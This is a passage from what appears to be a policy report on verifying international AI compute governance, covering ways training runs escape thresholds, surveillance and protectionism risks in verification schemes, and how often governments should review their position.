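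Developers are also finding ways to train models with less computing power or with chips spread across many places. Fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model to a new purpose, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used to train the original model. A developer can also train a large model, keep it private and use its answers to train a smaller one that stays below a legal threshold. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents, and in one case the machines exchanged results only once every 38 minutes. Someone could also split a large job into smaller ones, and one analysis found that training the language model BLOOM could in theory have appeared to cloud providers as 58 separate jobs.

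New on-chip features might become widespread in five and a half years at the earliest. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability halves every year, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would by then take about 220, even if the chips didn't improve. That is far below the scale of thousands of chips for which Baker and colleagues designed their checks. The halving rate is only an assumption, but the example shows how a feature could arrive too late for the danger that justified it.

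The computing needs of the most advanced training runs have doubled about every six months, so these runs have so far remained large and hard to hide. A treaty that limits these runs may therefore stay verifiable for longer than a ban on a particular dangerous ability, which gets cheaper to reproduce each year. But Ansari's most sceptical source argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, and that governing it would require unrealistic control over the world's computers. Ansari takes the objection seriously and thinks that the largest training runs could become hard to detect within a decade if distributed training keeps improving.

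A government using the procedure should give each position an expected end date. A capability that costs 10 and is worth 4 a year pays for itself in two and a half years, which is reasonable if the position should last for eight. A capability that takes six years to develop may not be reasonable. States with temporary leverage should also use it to obtain rights that will last. For example, while ASML's customers still have no other supplier, the Netherlands could ask that the company's long-term service contracts require regular evidence of where its lithography machines are.

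The checks that buyers need depend much less on where chips are made. A Kenyan ministry will want to know which model is answering its patients, regardless of whether the chips come from Taiwan, China or India. Kenya's position is weak, but the capabilities that suit it may stay useful for longer than those that suit a stronger state.

### Surveillance and protectionism

Every capability in the table gives officials information that they could misuse. Ansari reports warnings that oppressive governments could exploit chip registries. Ansari also reports warnings that large AI companies could influence the rules in their own favour, or that governments could use those rules to suppress academic and open-source work. An inspectorate that knows which chips a company rents also knows a lot about that company's business. If the inspectorate keeps records of customers' requests, it may learn what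 journalists or opposition parties ask an AI model.

Technical design can reduce this risk. An inspector who receives hashes and a "pass" or "fail" learns far less than one who reads the data. But Ansari notes that perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension. A government that wants to spy on users can also change the design later. Legal limits therefore matter as much as technical ones. A law could restrict the evidence to one stated purpose, require its deletion after a fixed time and make officials ask a court before they identify a user. These limits do little in a country whose courts can't enforce them. Such a country would do better to rule out checks that collect personal data, even if they are ready and needed, but it could still count chips and test models.

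Protectionism is harder to recognise because it can look like caution. Bernhardt and colleagues describe how governments shape AI rules to protect strategic industries. India, for example, could design its language tests around the way Sarvam's models work instead of making them fair to every supplier. Britain faces a similar temptation. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help set requirements for "sovereign assurance", in which domestic firms evaluate AI for critical infrastructure. They also see AISI's free testing software as a source of advantage for British companies. A country has good reason not to let a foreign company inspect the AI that runs its power grid, but much less reason to stop one from inspecting a chatbot that answers questions about parking permits.

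Officials can test their motives by asking whether they would accept the same evidence from a foreign supplier. They should publish the requirements and a sample of the tests, and let any supplier take the tests. If a foreign company passes but still can't sell its service, the rule serves some purpose other than verification. IFP's criteria for low-regret measures, described earlier, would exclude a scheme that someone is likely to misuse in this way.

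### How often to repeat the exercise

The parts of the exercise go out of date at different speeds. Britain lost and regained early access to American models in less than three weeks. The measured gap between open and closed models on cyber tasks narrowed within about a year. Laws, factories and large data centres usually take longer to change, as do verification capabilities. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a scalable system for verifying sensitive computations may take a few years of intense effort. A government that reconsidered everything every few months might never finish building one.

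A government could reasonably review its needs, readiness and allies' help once a year, and repeat the full profile of the country's position every two or three years. In a small ministry, one engineer and one lawyer could do the annual review by checking the reopening events, asking allies whether anything has changed, and re-rating the few techniques that are close to another category. It would help to finish before major international meetings, such as the UN's next Global Dialogue on AI Governance in New York in May 2027, where governments can look for partners to share a pilot.

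A government should repeat the relevant part of its review immediately, without waiting for the next scheduled one, if an ally restricts access, a supplier withdraws a model, or a new law changes which buildings inspectors can enter. It should also do this before signing a major contract for chips, data centres or AI services. The UAE negotiates such contracts often and might need several partial reviews a year. Kenya might need only one, before it agrees terms for the Microsoft and G42 campus.
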